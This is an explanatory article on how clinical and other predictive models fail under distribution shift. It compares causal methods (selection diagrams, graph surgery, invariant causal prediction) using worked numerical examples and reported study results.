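# Preventing distribution-shift errors during training: causal adjustment and invariance compared with detection and correction in use

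## Why a model that passed its tests can fail in use

A predictive model takes a set of inputs, such as a patient's age and blood results, and estimates an outcome using a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. Developers usually check the rule on cases they held back from the fitting. This works well as long as new cases arise in the same way as the old ones, but often they do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and in use. Researchers disagree about how best to handle it, particularly whether to do so before or after a model goes into service.

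In *Proactively Addressing Failures to Engineer Reliable Machine Learning Systems*, Subbaswamy describes a hospital model that used laboratory tests to predict a patient's risk of an adverse event. Its developers trained it on records from 2011 to 2013. It did very well when tested on 2014 data, but its performance fell sharply on 2015 data (the talk gives no error figures). The model had come to depend on doctors' habits in ordering tests, and those habits had changed, particularly when they measured lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients.

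Developers commonly hold back a random share of their records for testing. The test on 2014 data was stricter, since it used a whole later year. It still did not reveal the problem, presumably because doctors ordered tests in 2014 much as they had in 2013.

A predictive model can learn from when a blood test was ordered as well as from its result. Hospitals draw most routine blood samples early in the morning, so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour often means that a patient looked alarming. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that the hour of the order sometimes predicts death better than the result does. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, cite a study by Agniel and others in which the timing of the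 order mattered more to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. But the timing reflects what doctors do, and a hospital can change that by issuing new instructions, after which a model that relies on the timing can fail.

This dependence can be hard to see before a model is in use. The intensive care unit of the university hospital in Bern uses a system called BEACON to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded its predictions on the ward. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last lactate measurement grew from under 2 hours to over 22. BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it, but found only a minor effect. Their test left out the moments when a lactate or blood pressure reading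 was missing, which is when the laboratory data become outdated.

Hospitals change in many other ways. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking clinical prediction*, found that a model of hospital mortality lost 0.3 AUC on data from ten years later. AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, so 0.3 is most of the useful range. Dates in many medical datasets are randomly shifted to protect patients' privacy, so developers who use those datasets cannot see the decline.

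Sometimes a model fails because the way its input data is recorded has changed. In 2015, American hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt two commercial sepsis models from their published lists of inputs. The one that used diagnosis codes lost between 0.08 and 0.20 AUC over the years, and retraining it without the codes reduced the drop by 0.15. The other model, which had a more stable set of inputs, lost only 0.02 to 0.05.

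### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a year or a country, whose data have their own distribution. Much of the literature calls this a "domain". The training data come from the source environments, and the model has to work in the target environment. In the lactate case, the sources were the years 2011 to 2013, and the target was first 2014 and then 2015.

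The joint distribution P(X, Y) of the inputs X and the outcome Y can be factored as either P(X)P(Y | X) or P(Y)P(X | Y). The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, as when a clinic begins to admit older patients but a seventy-year-old has the same risk as before. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. In the remaining case, which many authors call concept shift, the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), changes. For example, a lactate test at three in the morning used to indicate that a doctor was worried, but now reflects a new ward routine.

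These shifts differ in how much damage they do. Under covariate shift, a rule that was right for every kind of patient is still right, and problems arise only for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data. Label shift changes P(Y | X), but a developer who knows the new prevalence of the outcome can use Bayes' rule to correct for the change. A changed relation is worse, because the rule is now wrong and the new one can't be learned from the old data.

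Real shifts also occur in combination. Two hospitals may differ in their patients, scanners and practices. If everything can change, the problem has no solution, because data from one distribution provide no guarantee about an arbitrary other one. Every method therefore needs some assumption about what stays the same, and much of the field bases its assumptions on causal reasoning.

### Causal graphs and stable mechanisms

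A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. A variable's parents are the variables that directly influence it. A mechanism is the process that produces a variable from its parents. In terms of probability, it is the distribution of the variable given its parents.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use a small medical example. A tool has to diagnose lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking (K), which the records omit, raises the risk of lung cancer. It also raises the risk of heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per mechanism:

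P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A)

Suppose another hospital prescribes aspirin differently. Then P(A | K) changes, but there is no reason for the other three factors to change with it, since a prescribing policy does not affect how tumours cause pain. The causal approach rests on the assumption that a mechanism in the world can stay fixed while the mechanisms around it change, which is fairly plausible in cases like this.

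Ordinary training does not fit the four factors separately, however. It fits P(T | A, C), the probability of cancer given everything on record, and that quantity is proportional to

P(C | T, A) · Σ P(K) P(T | K) P(A | K),

where the sum runs over smokers and non-smokers. The prescribing policy sits inside the sum. When the policy changes, the fitted relation changes too, even though the biology is exactly what it was.

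An intervention on a variable A, written do(A), sets A from outside, regardless of the value its parents in the causal graph would have given it. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into A. Intervening on A can have a different result from what observing A would suggest. Patients who take aspirin have lung cancer more often than patients who do not, because more of them smoke, but giving everybody aspirin would not cause lung cancer. We can think of a new environment as the old system after an intervention on part of it.

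Treatment policies raise the same difficulty. Schulam and Saria (2017) argue in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* that a model is a less reliable guide to decisions if it is sensitive to how doctors happened to treat patients in the training data, because treatment decisions are part of what changes.

### Causal, anti-causal and spurious features

A causal feature is an input that influences the outcome. An anti-causal feature is an input that the outcome influences, such as a symptom of a disease. Other inputs merely accompany the outcome, usually because the two share a cause. In the example, smoking would be a causal feature if the records contained it. Chest pain is anti-causal, and aspirin accompanies lung cancer through smoking.

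A spurious correlation is a link between an input and the outcome that helps prediction in training but may weaken or reverse elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most camels on sand, so a model can score well by sorting backgrounds, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. This definition depends on whether the correlation will hold in future, not on the direction of cause and effect.

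People run the two ideas together quite often, and it causes trouble. Chest pain is an effect of lung cancer, yet the way in which cancer and aspirin act on pain is the same in every hospital. To discard pain because it is "not causal" would be to throw away sound evidence. (Some care is needed in the use of it. The probability of cancer given pain still depends on how common cancer is and on how many patients take aspirin, even with the mechanism itself fixed.)

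A causal feature can also be unreliable. In a well-known case, a model that predicted death from pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) draw the causal graph for this case in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. The hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which helped them survive, so asthma influenced survival through the admission policy. But the model was meant to decide whom to admit, and that causal path did not exist for patients who had not yet been admitted. Using the model's prediction that asthmatics were at lower risk to make that decision would have been dangerous.

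A causal feature also fails when the mechanism that produces the outcome changes. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. As more people took them, older models of heart disease became less accurate at predicting the real risk. The fixed-mechanism claim is that P(Y | parents of Y) stays the same when other parts of the graph change, so it doesn't apply when the mechanism that produces Y changes.

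A model can become much less accurate when a correlation it relies on reverses. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) showed this in *I-SPEC*, using intensive-care records of 24,787 patients from three hospitals. They added a simulated variable for the time of day of laboratory measurements. Morning measurements were associated with death at the first hospital and night measurements at the third, with no association at the second. In the causal graph they then learned from the combined data, age was a cause of mortality, while measurement time was only correlated with it. A model that used every input and was trained at the first hospital had a median AUROC of 0.88 there, 0.86 at the second and 0.80 at the third. Because the shift was simulated, these figures measure the effect of a reversal on a model, but not how often reversals occur in hospitals.

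### A worked example with two features

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a non-medical example with two inputs. Arjovsky and colleagues wrote the following one to motivate invariant risk minimisation, a training method for finding relations that hold in every source environment. All the noise terms are independent and have mean zero.

- X1 is noise of variance 10.
- Y = X1 + E, where E is noise of variance 10.
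- X2 = Y + N, where N is noise of variance 1.

X1 is a causal feature and X2 an anti-causal one. The task is to predict Y with the smallest mean squared error.

With X1 alone the best prediction is X1 itself. It misses by E, so its error is 10.

With both features, the predictor has two estimates of Y, X1 with error variance 10 and X2 with error variance 1. Least squares weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, so the weights are 1/11 and 10/11. Substituting X1 = Y − E and X2 = Y + N and subtracting the prediction from Y leaves an error of (E − 10N)/11. The variance of this error is (10 + 100)/121 = 10/11, or about 0.91. By any ordinary test, the two-feature predictor is about eleven times better than one that uses X1 alone.

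In the target environment, X2 no longer depends on Y and is independent noise with variance 1, while the equations for X1 and Y are unchanged. The two-feature predictor still gives X2 a weight of 10/11, so its error is now (10/11)X1 + E − (10/11)X2, which has variance 1000/121 + 10 + 100/121 = 210/11, or about 19.1. The predictor that uses X1 alone still has an error variance of 10.

| Predictor | Error in training | Error after X2 becomes noise |
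|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | 0.91 | 19.09 |
| X2 alone | 0.95 | 20.91 |
| X1 alone | 10 | 10 |
| Always predict zero | 20 | 20 |

After the change, the model that looked best in training is barely better than predicting zero every time, and a model that uses only X2 is worse than that. Testing on held-out source data would not have revealed this, because X2 predicts Y very well in the source.

Replacing X2 with independent noise is a mild change. Arjovsky and colleagues also include a possible environment where X2 is fixed at one million, in which the two-feature predictor would be wrong by about 909,000.

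The rule "predict X1" is an invariant predictor, meaning that its relation to the outcome stays the same in every environment considered. In a second training environment, where the variances of X1 and E are both 20, the best weight on X1 alone is still 1, while the best weights on the two features together change to 1/21 and 20/21. However, the error of an invariant rule can vary between environments, and the error of "predict X1" is 20 in the second one because Y is noisier there.

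Other shifts in the same system, including some covariate shifts, are harmless. If the variance of X1 rises from 10 to 1,000 and X2 still follows Y, both predictors keep the same errors they had in training. The case for excluding X2 therefore depends on a forecast that its link to Y will weaken enough to outweigh the accuracy lost by excluding it in the meantime.

### Three positions

*Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) divides the work into preventing failures, noticing them when they occur, and repairing them, an approach borrowed from reliability engineering. A hospital can do all of these. The disagreement is over what to rely on, and there are three positions.

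Before deployment, advocates of prevention identify which relationships are likely to change and train the model so that its predictions do not depend on them.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error on the pooled data using every predictive feature. Its defenders argue that a model built for the worst case can do worse in its usual environments.

Others accept that nobody can list every change in advance, so they focus on monitoring the deployed model and correcting it when the data shift.

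## Prevention from a known causal diagram

The developer of a diagnostic tool often has no data from the hospitals that will use it. This rules out many methods for handling distribution shift, which reweight the training cases to resemble unlabelled records from the target environment. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues try to deal with the likely differences between environments during training instead. Other methods also need no target data and train against all shifts up to a chosen size, but their guarantees don't cover larger shifts.

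The developer usually knows something about how the data arise, for example that prescribing varies between hospitals but the way tumours cause pain does not. Subbaswamy and colleagues propose writing this knowledge as a causal graph and building a model that uses only the parts that stay fixed. A developer can train such a model on one hospital's data and use it at any other hospital that the graph describes.

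### Selection diagrams and stability

A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between environments. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim introduced it in their work on transportability, the study of when a finding from one population holds in another. Each extra node, called a selection node and written S, has an arrow into one variable, which is then called mutable. The mechanism producing a mutable variable may change in any way between environments. Leaving out the arrow is a stronger claim, because it means that the mechanism is the same in every environment.

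In the earlier lung cancer example, with smoking (K), cancer (T), aspirin use (A) and chest pain (C), the selection node has an arrow into aspirin use because prescribing varies between hospitals. The diagram describes a family of hospitals that differ only in P(A | K).

A predictor that uses a set of features Z is stable if P(T | Z) = P(T | Z, S), meaning that the target T is independent of the selection nodes S given Z. A developer can check this condition with d-separation, a standard set of rules for reading independence from a graph's arrows. Under these rules, two variables are independent, given the variables conditioned on, if every path between them is blocked. Conditioning on a common cause or a middle link in a chain blocks the path. A common effect blocks the path unless one conditions on it or on something it influences.

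The relevant path from the prescribing policy (S) to cancer (T) is S → A ← K → T, where A is aspirin and K is smoking. Because aspirin is a common effect of the policy and smoking, the policy does not affect a model that ignores aspirin and pain, but it does affect one that uses aspirin as an input. Taking aspirin is no sign of smoking at a hospital that gives it to nearly everyone, but it is a strong sign of smoking, and therefore also a sign of cancer, at a hospital that gives it mainly to smokers.

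### Causal feature selection

The simpler of two ways to get a stable model is to drop features. The developer uses d-separation to discard every subset of the recorded features that leaves an open path from S to T, fits an ordinary model on each remaining subset, and keeps the model with the lowest error on held-out source data. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this graph pruning.

Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, split the added error from using a subset of features into two parts. Transfer bias is the gap between the rule fitted in the source and the best rule for the same features in the target. Incomplete-information bias is the gap, within the target, between the best rule for those features and the best rule for all features. A stable subset has no transfer bias, but its incomplete-information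 bias may be large. Ordinary training on every feature removes the incomplete-information bias but allows transfer bias with no upper limit.

Selection does badly in the aspirin example. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path from the prescribing policy to cancer, and so does conditioning on pain, because pain is an effect of aspirin. The only stable set of features is the empty set, so the model predicts the overall cancer rate for every patient.

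*Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) uses "causal feature selection" in a different sense, to mean finding the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. This set contains everything useful for prediction in one environment, but a predictor that uses it need not be stable across environments. In the earlier example, the Markov blanket includes both X1 and X2, and the error of the predictor that used both rose from 0.91 to 19.09.

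### Graph surgery

Graph surgery keeps more information. Instead of dropping the features that depend on a changeable mechanism, it predicts from the distribution that would hold if someone had set those features from outside. For each patient, the imagined intervention sets aspirin to the value the patient actually has, so it changes nothing about the patient. On the graph, it deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from the selection node, and the prescribing policy can no longer influence the prediction. The result is

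P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A).

The model still uses aspirin to interpret a patient's pain, since pain despite a painkiller is more worrying, but it no longer uses aspirin as evidence that the patient smokes.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw the selection diagram and list the mutable variables M. Replace each hidden variable with a two-headed arrow between the variables it influences.
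2. Take each subset Z of the other recorded features and write down the target quantity P(T | Z, do(M)).
3. Run the identification algorithm, which either gives a formula for this quantity in terms of the observed data or fails.
4. Fit the terms of the formula with any learning method, and rescale so that the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1.
5. Compare the resulting models on held-out source data and return the best one. If step 3 failed for every subset, report failure.

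The identification algorithm is necessary because hidden variables can leave an interventional distribution undetermined, however much data the developer has. The algorithm sorts the recorded variables into groups linked by two-headed arrows. Cancer and aspirin form one group because they share the hidden cause smoking, and pain forms another. The joint distribution therefore splits into P(T, A) · P(C | T, A). To intervene on aspirin, the algorithm has to remove it from its group, which is possible if the group contains none of aspirin's direct effects. Aspirin's only direct effect is pain, which is in the other group, so the algorithm can sum P(T, A) over aspirin. This leaves P(T) and gives the formula above. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved that when the algorithm fails, no such formula exists.

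The outcome itself can be mutable, for example when the causes of cancer differ between regions. No subset of features is stable in that case, but surgery can still work by intervening on the outcome as well and predicting from the remaining term, P(C | T, A), the probability of the symptoms given the disease.

### The aspirin example in numbers

In this example with invented figures, a quarter of patients smoke. The probability of cancer is 0.28 for smokers and 0.04 for non-smokers, so P(cancer) is 0.1 overall. Among aspirin takers, the probability of chest pain is 0.4 for those with cancer and 0.05 for those without. Three hospitals differ only in which patients get aspirin. The task is to give the probability that an aspirin taker with chest pain has cancer.

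Surgery uses the overall prevalence:

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.085 = 0.47.

An ordinary model learns from the aspirin takers at its own hospital. If two-thirds of them smoke, cancer prevalence among them is 0.2, and the model outputs 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04) = 0.67.

| Who gets aspirin | Cancer among aspirin takers | True probability | Ordinary model | Surgery | Feature selection |
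|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly smokers (training hospital) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Smokers and non-smokers alike | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Almost only non-smokers | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

The ordinary model is exactly right at the training hospital and wrong at the other two. Surgery guarantees a prediction that stays the same when prescribing changes, but that prediction is correct only where aspirin is unrelated to smoking. Where almost only non-smokers get aspirin, the true figure is 0.30, so surgery is off by 0.17 and the ordinary model by 0.37.

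The loss is greater when the outcome is mutable, because surgery then leaves out prevalence altogether. This amounts to treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, so the same patient gets a score of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89. The score might still help to rank patients, but a doctor shouldn't read it as a probability.

### What the theorems guarantee

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their procedure is sound (any predictor it returns is stable) and complete (if it fails, no stable surgery predictor exists). Both proofs assume that the diagram is correct.

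They also prove that surgery solves strictly more problems than feature selection. Whenever a stable subset of features exists, one can rewrite its conditional distribution as an interventional one, so surgery will not fail. The aspirin example shows that surgery can also succeed when no stable subset exists.

Surgery can still remove more than necessary, because intervening on a variable deletes all the arrows into it, including the reliable ones. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* ranks three kinds of method from coarsest to finest, with conditioning first, then surgery, then counterfactual methods. Counterfactual methods can remove a single arrow by computing what value a variable would have had if one of its causes had been different. They can succeed where the other two fail, but they need further assumptions about the mathematical form of the mechanisms, such as linearity.

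Worst-case risk is the largest expected error over a stated set of environments, here all those that fit the diagram. For squared error, Subbaswamy and colleagues give two conditions under which surgery on the full set of features has the lowest worst-case risk of any continuous predictor. Both require the identification algorithm to succeed. In addition, the surgery formula must either equal an ordinary conditional distribution given some subset of features or not depend on the values of the mutable variables.

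The second condition holds in the following case. A drug (M) affects the outcome only through its level in the blood (Z), and unrecorded severity (U) influences both who gets the drug and how they fare. Prescribing varies. No subset of features is stable, not even the empty one, because the policy affects the outcome through the drug. But surgery gives

P(T | Z, do(M)) = Σ P(T | m, Z) P(m) = Σ P(T | Z, u) P(u),

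where the first sum runs over drug choices and the second over levels of severity. Neither factor in the last expression involves the prescribing policy.

The proof starts with any environment and constructs another in the family where the mutable variables are unrelated to their usual causes. Surgery is the best possible rule in the constructed environment, so no rival predictor has a lower error there. Either condition ensures that surgery has the same error in both environments, so a rival's worst-case error is at least as high as surgery's.

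The aspirin example meets neither condition, since its formula depends on aspirin and is not an ordinary conditional distribution. A further theorem, that surgery is optimal among all stable predictors, does apply to it, but "optimal" there means having the lowest error on held-out source data, because the procedure chooses by that error.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, show that using only some of the stable information can give better worst-case performance than using all of it. They assume that no common causes are hidden, and prove that using all of it is worst-case optimal unless the outcome directly influences a variable that is also downstream of one of the outcome's mutable effects.

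An invented variant of the aspirin case may make this clearer. Suppose doctors prescribe aspirin because of the cancer itself, and the aspirin works so well that pain is equally rare in takers with and without cancer. Among patients not on aspirin, pain has a probability of 0.8 with cancer and 0.1 without. Surgery then predicts 0.10 for every aspirin taker, and for the others 0.47 with pain and 0.02 without. In a hospital that gives aspirin to all its cancer patients and nobody else, surgery predicts only the overall prevalence, 0.10, for the cancer patients and gives false alarms for healthy people in pain. Its mean squared error is 0.101, compared with 0.090 for predicting 0.10 every time.

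Liu and colleagues propose a different way to choose among stable subsets. For each subset, they train a neural network to set the mutable variables so that the prediction error is as large as possible, then keep the subset with the smallest resulting error. They tested this on 757 people in an Alzheimer's study, using brain scans, genetic data and demographics to predict how well each person coped with daily activities. The environments were seven age groups, four for training and three for testing. The largest error in any test group was 1.40 for an ordinary model, 1.07 for surgery and 0.89 for their method. Surgery beat all the other existing methods in the comparison, but its rule for choosing among subsets was counterproductive here, because subsets with lower held-out error tended to have higher worst-case error.

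Search is slow in both methods. The Alzheimer's data had 2^25 possible subsets, which would have taken about 6.4 years to search. Liu and colleagues cut this to 42 hours by grouping subsets that the graph shows to be equivalent.

### Simulations and bike rentals

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested surgery on simulated data from the aspirin diagram, with continuous variables and linear relations. They varied the strength of the link from smoking to aspirin. Ordinary regression had the lowest error near the training environments, because aspirin predicted smoking well there. Its error grew quickly farther away, while surgery's stayed flat. This is because, in a linear system, surgery subtracts aspirin's effect from the pain score, and the remainder depends on cancer in the same way in every environment.

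The range of test environments favoured surgery. The training coefficients came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so nearly all of them lay between −2 and 2. The test coefficients were 100 evenly spaced values from −100 to 100, and only two of them fall in that interval. The simulation confirms that the theory works under very large shifts, but it doesn't show how well surgery would perform under moderate ones.

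The competing feature-selection method had no causal diagram and compared ten training environments to find a stable subset of features. The correct subset was the empty set, but in 70% of 500 runs the method kept every feature, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression.

The test on real data used 17,379 hourly records from a bike-rental scheme. The task was to predict rentals in a season absent from the training data, using temperature, "feels-like" temperature, humidity and wind. Nobody knew the true diagram, so Subbaswamy and colleagues assumed one in which the season changes the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind. The table gives mean squared errors. Anchor regression guards against shifts of limited size.

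| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Feature selection | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
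| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight cases and clearly lost in two, seasons 1 and 3 of the second year. Subbaswamy and colleagues call this competitive and note that surgery tended to win where ordinary regression had a high error, in seasons 3 and 4 of each year. It won in three of those four cases. In the other, season 3 of the second year, ordinary regression had its highest error, 47.7, and surgery's was 15% higher, at 54.8. That is disappointing for a method meant to limit the worst case. Surgery's average error over the eight cases was also higher, 34.7 against 33.9. Either the seasonal shifts were too mild for stability to help, or the diagram was wrong, and the test does not show which.

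### When the diagram is wrong or missing

The main objection to this approach is that developers rarely have a diagram they can trust. Even the aspirin example has a plausible gap. Doctors give aspirin to smokers because of heart disease, and heart disease also causes chest pain, yet the diagram has no such arrow. If the arrow is added, aspirin use becomes evidence of a second source of pain. The strength of that evidence depends on the prescribing policy, so P(C | T, A) is no longer the same in every hospital. Aspirin and pain now share a hidden cause, the identification algorithm fails for every formula that uses pain, and surgery can offer only the overall prevalence. A developer who had overlooked the arrow would get no warning and would deploy the model wrongly believing it was stable.

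*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes that the source and target have the same variables and the same graph, and that the developer knows which mechanisms shift. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) argues that such methods have done poorly on standard benchmarks partly because the structure they assume does not match the shifts that occur.

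One reply is to check how much the solution depends on the doubtful parts of the diagram. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest learning from data the class of graphs that fit equally well, and seeing how far the stable solution varies across it. Another kind of sensitivity analysis needs no complete graph. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) estimates how badly a finished model could perform if one specified part of the process changed. The user picks the variables that may shift, such as whether doctors order a test, the variables that must keep their distribution, such as age and medical history, and the fraction of cases to keep, say 60%. Among patients with the same age and medical history, the method keeps the 60% of cases with the highest expected loss given the chosen variables. The average loss on these cases is the worst-case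 risk.

Holding the patients fixed changes the worst case. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the features of a real diagnostic model shift, the worst case had a very different mix of ages, but the mix stayed the same when they let only test ordering shift. The method can't evaluate events that never occur in the data, so emergency department records provide little information about intensive care. A user can interpret the result as the effect of a new ordering policy only if the fixed variables include the common causes of ordering and outcome, which is again a causal judgement.

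Sensitivity analysis also casts doubt on the assumption that mechanisms can change in any way. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example about ordering medical tests, where the unrestricted worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Because no such hospital exists, the method lets the user limit the size of the shift. Surgery has no such limit, and it gives up accuracy partly to protect against such unrealistic shifts.

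A second reply is to learn the diagram, or enough of it, from data. Liu and colleagues did this in the Alzheimer's test, but their method requires that every mechanism that will shift in use has already shifted between the training environments. Magliacane and colleagues avoid estimating the whole graph. They use an automated theorem prover to check whether the independences found in the data imply that a candidate subset of features is stable. If the prover can't show this for any subset, the method makes no prediction. It also uses unlabelled data from the target, so it isn't purely preventive. On simulated problems with three system variables, it made a prediction in 121 of 200 cases. Its advantage over ordinary feature selection grew with the size of the shift, though it seemed to do worse when shifts were small. On blood measurements from mice with different genes disabled, it made no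 prediction in 170 of 1,000 cases and otherwise did about as well as the ordinary method. It could handle only about seven variables on a laptop.

Later work tends to allow for some remaining uncertainty about the graph. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) uses a Bayesian search to find variables that allow a treatment effect to carry over to another population, but it does not cover prediction. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), a developer who knows only a few of the graph's arrows and some of the shifting mechanisms gets several candidate feature sets instead of one.

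Partial transportability addresses cases where the diagram is known but doesn't determine a model's error in the target environment. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) compute the highest error a model could have in any target environment that fits both the diagram and the source data.

Their simplest case has one yes-or-no input X and one yes-or-no outcome Y, with a hidden common cause. However complicated the hidden cause is, Y can respond to X in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as X, or the opposite of X. Combining these with the two values of X gives eight types of individual, and a model of an environment is a list of the share of each type. The source data restrict these shares. The diagram also restricts them, because environments with a common mechanism must have the same corresponding shares. Finding the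 largest possible error is then a linear optimisation problem. The rule "predict the opposite of X" had errors of 0.11 and 0.06 in the two sources, and its error in the target could be at most about 0.18. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the list of shares with neural networks.

Another of their simulations shows that effects of the outcome, as well as its causes, can be safe predictors. A classifier using an unstable feature had errors of 1% and 4% in the sources and 49% in the target. One that used only the direct causes of the outcome had an error of 20% everywhere. A third used a single effect of the outcome whose mechanism was fixed, and had errors of 3% and 5% in the sources and 4% in the target.

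The same method can also train a model. It finds the worst environment for the current classifier, generates data from it, retrains on all the data generated so far, and repeats until the worst-case error stops rising. Jalaldoust and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was at least five, and the digit's colour agreed with the answer 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. The first generated environment had a strong link between colour and answer, so the classifier learned to use colour. The next one reversed the link. After training on both, the classifier had to rely on the digit's shape, and its worst-case error fell to about 0.25, the best achievable. Ordinary training had a worst-case error of 0.95, and invariant risk minimisation 0.65. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only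 their method had the selection diagram, which indicates that colour might change.

Partial transportability therefore doesn't remove the need for a diagram. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, take up both problems. They work with classes of graphs that are equally consistent with the data, and separately derive bounds for a target environment from source data. In their setting, an agent repeatedly chooses actions and observes rewards, so it can correct a loose bound by experimenting. A predictive model that has to work from its first day in a new hospital can't experiment in this way.

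## Prevention by learning what stays stable across environments

A developer who has no trustworthy causal diagram may still have data from several hospitals, years or countries. A relationship that differs between two of these sources may well differ again in the target, so comparing the sources can reveal what a model should not rely on. Developers usually pool and shuffle the records instead, which makes the training and test sets alike but hides how the data vary from source to source. In the cow example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows might stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. Grass predicts cows well in both countries and in the pooled photographs, so a developer would have to compare the two percentages to see that the link isn't fixed.

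*Against All Likelihood* (2026), an essay defending this approach, compares it to checking a fact against many sources. Before believing that Berlin is the capital of France, a sensible person would want to hear it from the radio, friends, newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers. But just as sources can share a mistake, a link can hold in every training environment, and so pass the check, yet break in the target environment.

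### Invariant causal prediction

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned the idea into a statistical procedure for finding the causes of an outcome. They assume that some set of features, S*, predicts the outcome through a linear rule with the same weights in every environment. They also assume that the noise around this rule is independent of those features and has the same distribution in every environment. Everything else about the features may change.

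The direct causes of the outcome form such a set if no environment changes the mechanism that produces the outcome and no hidden variable influences both the outcome and its causes. The main advantage over a selection diagram is that nobody has to know which other mechanisms changed.

The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty one.
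2. For each subset, fit one linear regression to the pooled data.
3. Compare the regression's errors between environments, and reject the subset if their mean or variance differs significantly.
4. Return the features that belong to every accepted subset.

At a significance level of 5%, all the returned features belong to S* with a probability of at least 95%, because the test rejects S* at most 5% of the time. When the test accepts S*, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection can't contain anything outside S*. Wrongly accepting another subset can remove features from the intersection but can't add any.

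A variant of the running example shows why the intersection matters. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The variance of X1 is 10 in one source and 20 in the other, while the noise in Y has variance 10 in both.

| Subset | Best weights, source 1 | Best weights, source 2 | Error variance in each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 and 30 | Reject |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | Accept |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.968 | 0.952 and 0.968 | Reject, given enough data |
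| X1 and X2 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 0.91 and 0.91 | Accept |

The rule that uses both features is as stable across these two sources as the causal rule, and far more accurate. Nothing in the data indicates that X2 might later become noise. The procedure still returns only X1, because X1 is the only feature that appears in both accepted subsets.

The table also shows how cautious the method is. The two figures for X2 are so close that a small dataset might not reveal the difference. The test would then accept X2 alone as well, the three accepted subsets would have no feature in common, and the answer would be empty. With only one environment, the answer is almost always empty. An empty answer makes no unsupported causal claim, which suits a scientist looking for causes, but it leaves a developer who needs a predictor with only the average outcome.

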